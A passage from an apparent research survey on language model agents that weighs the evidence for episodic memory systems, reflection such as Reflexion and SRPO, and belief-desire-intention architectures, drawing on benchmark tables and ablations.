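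Most of the self-reflection module's benefit probably came from a filter that stopped the agent from wasting steps, rather than from reflection. The module dropped about 20 actions per episode, mostly because they were impossible at that moment, and called the critic only 1.35 times. When dos Santos and Oliveira raised the limit on critic calls from three to six, the score fell from 64.33 to 52.95.

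### Comparisons with simpler alternatives

The least demanding test of a memory system is to compare it with having no memory. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on six-step shopping tasks in which later purchases depend on earlier ones. The model saw only the current step and whatever the memory system returned from previous steps. Without memory, it solved 23.8% of the steps. With Mem0, which extracts facts from past exchanges and retrieves them by meaning, it solved 31.6%, and with two other systems it solved 31.1% and 26.1%. The gain from Mem0 was 16.5 points with GPT-5.5, 7.2 with Claude Opus 4.8 and zero with Gemini 3.5 Flash. No system got all six steps right in more than 1.4% of runs.

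These results show that an agent does better with some memory than with none. The experiment did not test pasting the earlier questions and answers into the prompt, which would have been easy for six steps. It therefore can't show that a memory system is worth building for such tasks.

Other researchers do compare memory systems with the full history. They usually test on LoCoMo, a set of questions about personal conversations of around 300 turns, and LongMemEval, which has 500 questions about a user's past chat sessions. *Memori* (2026), *ZenBrain* (2026), and Fan and colleagues each introduce a memory system and make this comparison. Chen, Gu and colleagues do the same in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), where they test many existing systems before building one called AutoMEM. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

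| Benchmark and study | Full history in the prompt | The study's own memory system | Mem0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LoCoMo, *Memori* | 87.5 | 82.0 | 62.5 |
| LoCoMo, Chen and colleagues | 61.5 | 67.3 | – |
| LoCoMo, Fan and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.7 | 59.2 | 46.2 |
| LoCoMo, Fan and colleagues, Qwen-3.5-9B | 61.2 | 56.6 | 48.1 |
| LongMemEval, Fan and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.6 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
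| LongMemEval, Fan and colleagues, Qwen-3.5-9B | 55.0 | 58.0 | 56.6 |
| LongMemEval, *ZenBrain* | 52.2 | 47.7 | – |

The full history beat the new system in four of the seven comparisons, even though each team was testing a system it had built. When the new system won, it won by 0.5 to 5.8 points. Mem0, which none of these teams built, beat the full history once, by 1.6 points.

The case for memory is stronger on cost. *ZenBrain*'s seven-layer memory, modelled on neuroscience, scored within 4.5 points of giving the model the full history, and it used 963 tokens per question instead of about 105,700. That count excludes building the memory, which lowers the total cost only if the agent uses the same memory for enough questions. Chen and colleagues found that, for questions about agents' past runs, a light memory became cheaper than plain text search after about two questions and a heavily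 structured one after about 32.

Plain text search competes well with dedicated memory systems. Chen and colleagues tested DCI-Lite, an agent that stores the raw text in files and searches it by keyword. On LoCoMo, where a whole conversation fits in the prompt, DCI-Lite scored 45.0%, against 61.5% for the full-history baseline. On questions about 9,811 Wikipedia passages, far too many for the prompt, it scored 87.5% against 58.0%. Across all the tasks in the study, DCI-Lite had the best average rank of the existing methods, followed by the full-history baseline and then by every dedicated memory system. AutoMEM later overtook it by giving the same kind of searching agent an index as an additional tool.

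Fan and colleagues found a similar result on conversations in which facts change over time. With embedding search over the raw conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 20.5% of questions correctly, slightly more than with any existing memory system and well above the 14.9% it scored with the full history. It scored 36.3% with StateMem, but StateMem's design mirrors the traps Fan and colleagues built into the questions, and they treat the margin as an upper bound.

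Scores for the same system vary widely between studies. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) notes that a single system can score 58%, 66% or 92% depending on the source, because studies differ in how they load the data, prompt the model and judge the answers. Mem0's publicly reported score on LongMemEval is 93.4%, but it scored 56.6% and 59.4% in Fan and colleagues' tests. *ZenBrain* warns against comparing such figures, since each comes from the system's own pipeline. The 96.6% reported for another system, MemPalace, measures how often the right passage was among the first five retrieved, not how often the answer was correct.

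Independent tests can go wrong too. LightMem scored 62.0% on LoCoMo in Chen and colleagues' study but under 3% in Fan and colleagues', close to the score for having no memory. The two teams used different models, but a gap that large suggests LightMem wasn't working properly in Fan and colleagues' test. Chen and colleagues also found that a lenient judge can reverse the systems' ranking. Comparisons within one study are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons across studies, but they still depend on whether the team got other groups' software to run well.

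### Storage, selection or timing?

Episodic memory can help an agent by storing information, selecting what to show the model, or showing it at the right time. The evidence is strongest for selection. The main requirement for storage is that the system doesn't discard the answer.

Chen and colleagues tested storage separately from retrieval. They took 60 questions about agents' past runs, such as which step opened a certain page, and checked whether each answer was still in the system's memory. HippoRAG, which turns text into a network of facts about people and things, had kept only 10% of the answers, because step numbers and actions don't fit its format. PlugMem, which keeps the raw record alongside its summaries, had kept 98%. But PlugMem answered only 17% to 25% of the questions in the full benchmark correctly, while a model given the full history answered 27% to 44%. PlugMem's retrieval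 step returned a short note that often lacked the needed detail, and the model had no way to retrieve more.

Even a complete record of past attempts helps only if it suits the new task. In *Learning How to Remember*, Liang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the raw records of similar earlier tasks. Success on familiar kinds of ALFWorld household tasks rose from 55.0% to 67.1%, but the score on ScienceWorld, whose tasks vary more, fell from 19.2 to 17.6. Distilled versions of the records helped on both. Chen and colleagues tested a different small model on ALFWorld and found no gain from memory. It succeeded 46.7% of the time without memory and 43.3% with the best memory system. Giving it a single sheet of rules distilled from expert runs raised its success rate to 71.7%. The model was able to use advice, but the memory systems had recorded what happened in particular episodes rather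 than the procedure for succeeding.

Most systems select records by relevance, and Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, tested how well relevance predicts usefulness. A note recommending recursion, for example, may be relevant to every problem about searching a tree, but it will crash the program on a very large tree. Their system, BEAM, first finds six candidate memories by similarity. A small trained model then reads the task and each memory and predicts the probability $v$ that the memory will help, in the form of a distribution:

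$$v \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad E[v] = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represent evidence that the memory helps and evidence that it doesn't, and both start at 1. Unlike a success rate alone, the distribution shows how much evidence there is. One success in one attempt gives $\text{Beta}(2,1)$, with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.24, while 97 successes in 100 give $\text{Beta}(98,4)$, with a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.02. BEAM draws a random value from each distribution, so that uncertain memories are sometimes tried, and combines it with the similarity score. After the task, it runs a leave-one-out ablation, repeating the attempt without each memory in turn, and uses any change in the result to train the predictor.

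Xu and colleagues tested BEAM on mathematics, science, philosophy and general exam questions and on programming problems. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average score was 48.2% without memory and 53.4% with BEAM. Five other retrieval and memory systems scored between 48.1% and 49.5%, and two of them were slightly below the score without memory. When BEAM selected memories by similarity alone, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the ablations. BEAM uses more computation than the other systems because it makes several attempts and has a judge pick the best. But when Xu and colleagues gave three of those systems the same number of attempts on two benchmarks, all three still scored lower than BEAM on both.

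Relevance is therefore useful for narrowing down records but poor for making the final selection, though even BEAM never gives predicted usefulness more than half the weight. Retrieving more records doesn't make up for poor selection. In Waseem and colleagues' shopping tasks, Acontext retrieved the most records but had the smallest gain. By an automatic estimate, the model used 15% of what Acontext returned, compared with 84% for Mem0.

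A model can also pick the wrong fact from a prompt that contains the right one. Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash every session it needed for 306 LongMemEval questions, and it got 36 wrong. Judges from two model families agreed that 16 of these errors came from using outdated or incomplete facts, although human annotators were less inclined to make that diagnosis. In one case, a user mentioned a small fish tank once and then talked at length about a bigger one. When asked for the number of tanks, the model left out the small one, even though the question explicitly included it.

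To correct such errors, Fan and colleagues had the model list every change to the relevant facts before answering. On their own benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this raised Mem0's score from 28.3% to 71.7% and keyword search's from 21.7% to 70.0%. In a control where the model instead wrote general notes of the same length, Mem0 reached 56.7% and keyword search 48.3%. The model also received the full transcript in both conditions, so the choice of store hardly mattered. On LongMemEval, the same model did about as well with general notes as with the list of changes.

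There is less evidence on the timing of reminders. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, to monitor an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. After each step, the second model reads the last eight messages and updates a bank of facts and past attempts, deleting outdated entries. It then either sends the agent a short reminder or sends nothing. The team tested this setup on τ²-Bench, a set of 278 simulated customer service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. In one airline case, a customer claimed Gold status that the records didn't support. The agent without reminders paid compensation anyway. In the run with reminders, the second model reminded the agent to rely on the records.

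| Version | Success rate, average of the three domains | Success rate, all conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| No memory | 57.5 | 55.0 |
| Selective reminders | 64.3 | 61.2 |
| A reminder at every step | 63.5 | 61.5 |
| Whole memory bank in the prompt | 61.5 | 58.6 |
| Reminders based on recent messages only | 61.0 | 60.8 |
| Mem0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The agent scored 2.8 points lower on the domain average when it saw the whole bank than when it received selective reminders. Over all conversations the gap was 2.6 points, or about seven conversations, which is well within the noise for a test of this size. The gap also reflects selection as much as timing, because a reminder picks out one item from the bank. Testing whether staying silent helps isolates timing better, and the result was a tie, with selective reminders ahead by 0.8 points on one average and behind by 0.3 on the other.

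The memory bank may account for little of the improvement. Without it, the watcher received only recent messages, but the agent still improved by 5.8 points across all conversations, compared with 6.2 for the full system. Much of the gain may have come from a better model's advice, since the watcher ran on Opus 4.6 and the agent on the weaker Sonnet 4.5. When both ran on Opus 4.6, the gain on τ²-Bench fell to 2.5 points.

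## Does reflection improve an agent?

Reflection helps most when something outside the model has already shown that the attempt failed. When models from 2023 had to find their own mistakes, their scores often fell. Training also matters. One small model gained almost nothing when prompted to reflect, but improved a great deal after researchers trained it to write and use reflections.

A reflection step has to detect an error and then work out a remedy. Outside feedback, such as a failed test or a lost game, takes over the detection. Success with such feedback is therefore weak evidence that a model can notice its own errors. (The reflections in Generative Agents were different again, since they were general conclusions from many memories rather than assessments of an attempt.)

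### Reflexion and its success signal

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known reflecting agent. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, a third component reads the record and the score and writes a short note on what went wrong. The scaffold then resets the environment, and the actor tries again with the note in its prompt. The scaffold usually keeps only the last one to three notes, and the loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt.

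In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, then looked for a lamp on desk 2 and failed, although there was one on desk 1. In its reflection, the agent noted where the lamp was and planned to find it first. On the next trial, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

Over 12 trials, Reflexion completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks, 22 percentage points more than a ReAct agent. The ReAct agent could also restart after a failure, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gap. The evaluator in this run was a hand-written rule that triggered a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The simulator reported when a task was complete.

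On HotpotQA, the success signal was stronger. After each attempt, the scaffold compared the answer with the correct one and let the agent retry only the questions it had got wrong, so its score could not fall. Shinn and colleagues also ran an ablation on 100 questions with the supporting passages supplied. An agent that wrote reflections scored 8 points higher than one given only the raw record of its last attempt. This comparison isolates the effect of the written reflections, but the difference amounts to only eight questions.

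For programming tasks, the agent wrote and ran its own unit tests, so Shinn and colleagues could remove the feedback and the reflection separately. The table shows the percentage of 50 hard Rust problems that GPT-4 solved.

| | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without reflection | 60 | 60 |
| With reflection | 52 | 68 |

Reflection lowered the score by 8 points without tests and raised it by 8 points with them. Shinn and colleagues argue that an agent without tests can't tell whether its program already works, so it keeps editing and breaks correct code. This is plausible, but each 8-point difference is only four problems.

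The agent's own tests also have to be good, because a wrong program that passes them ends the loop before the agent can fix it. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, only 1.4% of the programs that passed the agent's tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised the score from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% of the passing programs were wrong, and the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%.

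Reflexion also failed for other reasons. StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, solved 26% of HumanEval problems with or without it. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent has to find the product a customer describes. Shinn and colleagues stopped that experiment after four trials because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't helpful.

### Correction without outside feedback

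*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested self-correction with and without the answer key. The models answered a question, reviewed the answer for problems and then answered again. In one condition, the experimenters used the key to stop the loop as soon as the answer was correct. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

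| Model and test | First answer | Corrected with the answer key | Corrected without it, two rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

A little algebra shows why the answer key matters so much. Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are right, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The new score is

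$$p' = p + (1-p)\,c - p\,h$$

so the review helps only if $c/h > p/(1-p)$. The answer key sets $h$ to zero, and any correction at all then counts as a gain. Without the key, GPT-3.5 on GSM8K would have to fix wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. For GPT-4, with 95.5% correct to begin with, the ratio is 21. The more accurate a model already is, the better it has to be at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

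GPT-3.5 was bad at reviewing its own answers. In one example, it correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When asked to find problems with its answer, it said the calculation was wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell most on CommonSenseQA because its wrong options look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to review its answer makes it more likely to switch to another option.

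The size of the loss depended on the model and the wording of the prompt. GPT-4-Turbo, the newest model in the study, fell from 91.5% on GSM8K to 90.0% after two rounds of review with the default prompt, and to 91.0% when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain. Huang and colleagues tested this model on only 200 questions, so these drops are too small to distinguish from chance. The study gives strong evidence that unaided review didn't help these models on these tests, but weaker evidence that it harms performance in general.

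Two other experiments by Huang and colleagues explain why earlier results had looked better. The first compared methods using the same number of model responses. Several copies of GPT-3.5 debating their answers to GSM8K reached 83.0% with nine responses per question, while taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%. The second tested a change to the first prompt in Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model critiques and rewrites its own text. Self-Refine had improved results on writing passages that use 20 to 30 given concepts, but the instruction to use all of them was clear only in the feedback. With that instruction in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

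These results come from 2023 models and don't establish a limit for later ones. Researchers have since trained models to correct themselves. *SRPO* compares such methods on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the model scored 72.2% with ordinary reinforcement learning. It scored 77.9% with SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to improve its answer on a second turn, and 77.2% with RISE, which fine-tunes a model on records of repeated improvement. Adding a reflection prompt to the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gave 73.4%. Across four mathematics tests, that prompt added between 0.3 and 1.5 points, so it no longer lowered accuracy, but the gain was small for the extra text.

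### Repeating the original failure

Most of these tests have one right answer per question. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) chose a task with many acceptable answers and strict rules. They asked eight models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of trick questions. In one well-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. To be valid, a new item had to have a single right answer and a tempting wrong one, be clear and not too complicated, and not copy an existing item.

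In each of the 64 sessions, a model first produced four items. Three language models judged them, and an item failed if any judge rejected it on any criterion. The model then explained why its items had failed and wrote itself three kinds of advice: an explanation, a set of keywords and step-by-step instructions. It tried again with each kind of advice, and once more with none. The model had some outside feedback, since the scaffold showed it which items had failed.

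The average share of valid items rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. It rose from 17.2% to 28.1% when the models had to invent items, and from 28.9% to 60.2% when they could adapt existing trick questions. As in Reflexion's HotpotQA test, the experimenters kept every item that had passed the first time, so the score couldn't go down. Much of the gain came from having a second chance, since plain retrying did about as well as retrying with keywords or instructions. Only retrying with explanations did better on average, and that advantage wasn't statistically significant within six of the eight models.

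Weatherhead and colleagues then looked at the 567 second attempts that failed. Of these, 85.4% failed in the same category as the first attempt, for example by copying a known item again. Some repetition is expected by chance because a few categories account for most failures. To estimate how much, the researchers randomly reassigned the failure categories among attempts at the same task with the same kind of advice. This gave an average repetition rate of 74.7%, with 95% of the random results between 72.1% and 77.3%. The actual rate was about 11 percentage points above that average.

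In one session, o4-mini chose a riddle about a patch of lily pads that keeps doubling in size. It reasoned that the riddle was widely shared but not part of the Cognitive Reflection Test, though it is one of the test's standard items. After this choice failed, o4-mini submitted the same riddle with the same justification. It could state the rule but didn't check the riddle against it.

Some of the 11 points in the repetition test may reflect differences between models, because the random reassignment mixed the failures of all eight. If one model tends to copy and another tends to write items that are too hard, each will repeat its own kind of failure more often than the pooled rate predicts, whatever its reflections contain. Even so, a reflection that worked should have stopped the model from repeating its usual failure. Another weakness is that the judges agreed only moderately with human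 raters.

Five of the eight models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. They gained about 22 points on average, the same as the other three. This suggests that more thinking before an answer didn't automatically improve the review afterwards, though the evidence covers only the reasoning models of 2025 on one unusual task.

### Training agents to reflect

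An untrained model may write poor reflections or ignore good ones. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B to do both better. Their method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts at the same task, with a written reflection after each failure. It also changes what counts as a good first attempt. If $g^{(n)}$ is the reward from attempt $n$, the first attempt earns credit for the later ones:

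$$G^{(0)} = g^{(0)} + \gamma\, g^{(1)} + \gamma^2 g^{(2)}, \qquad \gamma = 0.6$$

With a reward of 1 for success, and ignoring discounting within an attempt, a failed first attempt receives 0.6 instead of 0 if the next attempt succeeds. This encourages the agent to explore. The reflection's reward comes from the next attempt, so training favours reflections that lead to success.

Jiang and colleagues varied what the agent carried over from one attempt to the next, and trained a separate agent for each version. The tasks were Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), MineSweeper (a logic game), and WebShop. The figures are success rates within three attempts.

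| Carried between attempts | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Histories only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Carrying only reflections worked best on every task, but for different reasons. On Sokoban, adding reflections to the histories raised success by 21.1 points, and then dropping the histories made almost no difference. On WebShop, adding reflections to the histories made no difference, and the 3.7-point gain came from dropping the histories, so reflections were useful there mainly as a short replacement for a long record. On MineSweeper, both changes helped. Every version carried reflections, histories, or both, so the experiment can't show how much three fresh attempts would have achieved with the same training.

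These results apply to agents that Jiang and colleagues trained to use reflections. When they prompted the untrained model with Reflexion's method, it solved 12.1% of the Sokoban puzzles within three attempts, compared with 12.9% with a plain prompt. Reflexion's method scored 9.8% on MineSweeper and 3.5% on WebShop, compared with 8.6% and 2.3% for the plain prompt. LaMer's agents, which were trained for several attempts, did worse on their first attempt at MineSweeper and WebShop than the best agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning (44.1% against 52.0%, and 67.8% against 73.4%). Their training also took about twice as long.

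Another approach uses reflection only during training. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model attempt a task, read the feedback, write a reflection and try again. Reinforcement learning rewards both attempts and the reflection. A memory stores reflections that led to success, and the model uses them when it writes later ones. The model then learns to reproduce the successful second attempts from the task description alone, so the finished agent works without reflecting.

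Shi and colleagues tested two small models on HotpotQA, Sokoban and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen grid without falling into a hole. The models had to learn the rules of Sokoban and FrozenLake by playing. In the version without reflection, the model still got a second attempt, along with the full record of its first and a general instruction to do better. The table gives the average final reward, where 1 is perfect.

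| Model and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Full method | Without memory | Without reflection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

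Removing reflection lowered the reward in all six settings, by between 0.04 and 0.34. But reflection accounts for only part of the method's most striking result. On Sokoban, second attempts and training on the successful ones raised Qwen3-4B's reward from 0.06 to 0.59 without reflection, and reflection added another 0.28. The ablation also replaces a short note with a long history, because in the full method the agent sees the reflection during its second attempt but not the record of its first. LaMer's results on WebShop show that dropping a history can help by itself.

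The memory of past reflections mattered much less. Removing it made no difference in two settings, lowered the reward by 0.02 to 0.08 in three, and raised it from 0.20 to 0.24 for Olmo3-7B on Sokoban. Shi and colleagues think a model that reflects poorly may store wrong lessons early and keep reusing them. That could well happen, but the table has no error bars, and a difference of 0.04 may be noise.

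Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, apply the idea to unreliable tools. They logged 24,510 error messages from agents' tool calls, sorted them into eight families and injected similar errors into 557 simulated environments. Nine models attempted tasks in these environments, and an analyser extracted 1,170 recovery rules by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. They then trained Qwen3-8B on three kinds of example. In the first, the scaffold restored the state just before the first wrong step, and the model continued with the relevant rule in its prompt. In the second, the model restarted the task with the rule, and in the third, a simulated user corrected it partway through. They kept only the successful runs and deleted the rule from the prompt before training, so that the model had to learn to recover without it.

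After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the model averaged 58.6 on five tool-use benchmarks and 29.1 on AgentNoiseBench, which tests agents under noisy conditions, ahead of the other reflection methods in the comparison. These scores combine the effects of reflection, practice with broken tools and lessons from other models, some far larger, so they show that the full method works but not how much of the gain comes from reflection.

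### Does the content of a reflection matter?

With its placebo controls, *SRPO* provides the most direct test of whether a reflection's content matters. Like Shi and colleagues' method, it uses reflection only in training.

The model attempts a problem, learns whether it succeeded and writes two to five bullet points on what went wrong or what mattered. With these points $p$ placed before the problem $x$, the model acts as a teacher for the version of itself that sees only $x$. The student writes a solution, and each token $a_t$ in it (a word or part of a word) earns a reward

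$$r_t = \log \pi(a_t \mid p, x, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the token and $a_{<t}$ is the solution so far. If a token has a probability of 0.2 without the reflection and 0.4 with it, its reward is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Training compares each reward with the average for the solution and makes the above-average tokens more likely. A reflection that doesn't change the probabilities teaches the student nothing.

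The controls replaced the reflections with other text. Mismatched reflections came from another problem in the same batch and were nearly the same length. Shuffled reflections had their words or sentences in random order. The template gave the same general advice for every problem, such as checking each step and considering edge cases. In the outcome-only control, the model was told only whether its previous attempt was correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, and the success rate on WebShop.

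| Reflection during training | AIME'24 | WebShop |
|---|---:|---:|
| Matched to the problem | 73.3 | 64.7 |
| Template | 67.8 | 57.2 |
| Outcome only | 67.2 | 56.8 |
| Shuffled sentences | 66.8 | 56.1 |
| Mismatched | 66.5 | 55.8 |
| Shuffled words | 66.2 | 55.4 |
| None | 65.8 | 54.2 |

Matched reflections added 7.5 points on AIME'24 and 10.5 on WebShop. Mismatched ones added only 0.7 and 1.6, which is within the error, so extra text of the right length and style doesn't explain the benefit. General advice and the outcome alone added between 1.4 and 3.0 points. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 7.5 points is about two more correct answers, even if it is an average over several training runs. WebShop is much larger and gives the same ranking, which makes the result more convincing.

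The content also had to be concise, as reflections with more than ten points lowered the AIME'24 score to 70.0%. LaMer's agents started afresh when they carried only reflections. When the model here instead kept adding reflections to an ongoing attempt, it scored 66.3%, barely better than with no reflection. Reflections from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave 71.5%, slightly less than the model's own. Two human raters judged 8% to 10% of a sample of the model's reflections to be harmful, but discarding the 8% with the worst automatic scores changed the result by only 0.3 points.

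Oddly, reordering the sentences of a reflection removed most of its benefit, although a short list of advice should be just as useful in any order. *SRPO* attributes this to the loss of a coherent line of reasoning. Judging by the paper's own example, that reasoning may be a worked solution. For a problem about the area of a triangle, the matched reflection gives the base, then the height, and then the formula with the answer, 6, but it doesn't diagnose a mistake. The placebo controls therefore show that the content has to fit the problem, but not that the model benefits from examining its own errors. A control with a correct solution and no comment on the failed attempt would separate the effect of seeing a solution from the effect of examining errors.

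## Do explicit beliefs, desires and intentions improve an agent?

There is too little evidence to say whether BDI structure as a whole improves a language model agent. A limited literature search found only two comparisons of an agent with and without this structure, and in both, removing it also removed something else the agent needed. Experiments on individual parts are more informative. In one, linking each intention to the evidence behind it mattered more than storing the intention. In another, planning raised the win rate, but reflection and revision by a language model did not.

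### The BDI cycle

A BDI agent keeps its beliefs, desires and intentions in separate stores and updates them in a fixed order. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the steps. Textbooks usually write them as follows, where $B$, $D$ and $I$ are the stores, $p$ is what the agent has just perceived, and $\pi$ is the plan it will carry out.

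$$B \leftarrow \text{revise}(B, p), \quad D \leftarrow \text{options}(B, I), \quad I \leftarrow \text{filter}(B, D, I), \quad \pi \leftarrow \text{plan}(B, I)$$

Belief revision adds the new information and resolves conflicts with older beliefs, though the result can still be wrong. Option generation then produces desires, which may conflict with one another. For example, a delivery robot may have one desire to set off immediately and another to recharge. Filtering turns some desires into intentions, which must be achievable and mutually consistent. Finally, the agent selects a plan for an intention, acts on it and observes what happens.

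Most BDI agents choose their plans from a library that programmers have written, rather than inventing them. In AgentSpeak, a programming language for such agents, each plan consists of a goal, guard conditions and a list of actions. As *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) explains, an agent considers a plan only while the agent holds its goal, and adopts the plan only if the guard conditions are met. The agent then carries out the actions in order.

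The cycle also needs a rule for when to reconsider an intention. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) lists new evidence, a violated precondition and excessive risk as possible triggers. The rule should keep the agent from following a plan that has stopped making sense, without making it reconsider so often that it may never finish anything.

### Why commit to an intention?

Bratman's argument starts from the fact that people have limited time and attention. Once someone settles on an intention, they think about how to carry it out, such as which route to take, and stop considering options that are incompatible with it. They can then base later plans on the intention, and other people can rely on it.

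How firmly an agent should commit to a plan depends on how fast its surroundings change. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested simple agents in a simulated world where opportunities appeared and vanished. Agents that finished each plan before reconsidering did better than agents that reconsidered after every step when the world changed slowly, but worse when it changed fast.

Rao and Georgeff made commitment precise in a logic of possible worlds, in which each world has a branching tree of futures. One of their rules defines a "single-minded" agent:

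$$\text{INTEND}(AF\varphi) \rightarrow A\big[\text{INTEND}(AF\varphi)\ U\ (\text{BEL}(\varphi) \lor \neg\text{BEL}(EF\varphi))\big]$$

$AF\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ eventually comes true in every future, and $EF\varphi$ means that it does in at least one. The $A$ before the bracket means "in every future", and $U$ means "until". An agent that intends to bring about $\varphi$ therefore keeps that intention until it believes that $\varphi$ is true or no longer believes that $\varphi$ is possible. A "blind" agent drops the intention only when it believes that $\varphi$ is true. An "open-minded" agent keeps the intention only while $\varphi$ remains one of its goals.

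The logic also separates an intention from its expected side effects. Someone can intend to have a tooth pulled and believe it will hurt without intending the pain.

### A BDI engine with a language model

In some designs, a conventional BDI program keeps control and the language model does a narrower job. *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024) describes such an agent, NatBDI, built for the science tasks in ScienceWorld. Its plans are written in structured English. For example, if the task is to get the metal pot and the agent is in the kitchen and sees a closed cupboard, one plan is to open the cupboard and take the pot.

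NatBDI's language model, a version of RoBERTa with 355 million parameters, only judges whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "this room is called the kitchen" implies "you are in the kitchen". A plan applies if every one of its conditions $c$ follows from at least one belief $b$:

$$B \models C \iff \text{for every } c \in C \text{ there is a } b \in B \text{ such that } b \text{ implies } c$$

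If no plan applies or the plan fails, a separate policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses the actions.

*Let Me Talk to You!* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) presents ChatBDI, in which a language model translates between people and existing BDI agents. A user might tell an agent in plain English about a bid of 255 euros for a flight from Paris to Athens. The model converts the sentence into a formal message, and the agent adds the bid to its beliefs. The agents run on Jason, an interpreter for AgentSpeak, and ChatBDI does not change their reasoning cycle.

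ChatBDI's weak point is translating user messages. Averaged over many models and settings, it identified the type of message, such as a statement or a question, 63.6% of the time. It produced exactly the right content 25.2% of the time, and the best model reached 45%. Some errors were only wrong capitals or quotation marks, but others changed the meaning, so an agent could follow the BDI cycle correctly and still act on something the user never said. Gatti and colleagues did not compare ChatBDI with an agent that lacks BDI structure.

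### Beliefs, desires and intentions as prompt fields

A simpler approach is to write the three terms into a prompt. *From Blueprint to Reality* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this in SocaSim, a simulation of older adults based on Robert Putnam's theory of social capital, which explains cooperation through social networks, trust and norms. In each round, some agents propose joint projects and their neighbours accept or reject them. Under "Belief" in the prompt, the agent must assess how reliable the partner is. Under "Desire", it must say whether it cares most about trust, benefit or avoiding risk, and under "Intention", it must decide.

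After accepting the project, an agent must decide privately, in response to a second prompt, whether to honour its commitment. The prompt includes the immediate gain from breaking it. This suits a study of cooperation, since people do break promises, but it is close to the opposite of an intention in Bratman's sense, because accepting the project settles nothing and the agent has to weigh the whole matter again.

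Other prompts keep the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions fixed. In *Large Language Models as Theory of Mind Aware Generative Agents* (2025), a model reads a sample conversation and writes several combinations of the three. The scaffold picks one combination at random and includes it in the prompt whenever the agent speaks. The intention stays in the prompt, but the model may not follow it.

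### What commitment adds when a road closes

Suppose a delivery agent intends to take medicine to a clinic by noon. Its library has two plans for this goal. One sends the van across the bridge when the bridge is open, and the other sends it round the ring road when the bridge is closed. The agent adopts the first plan and sets off.

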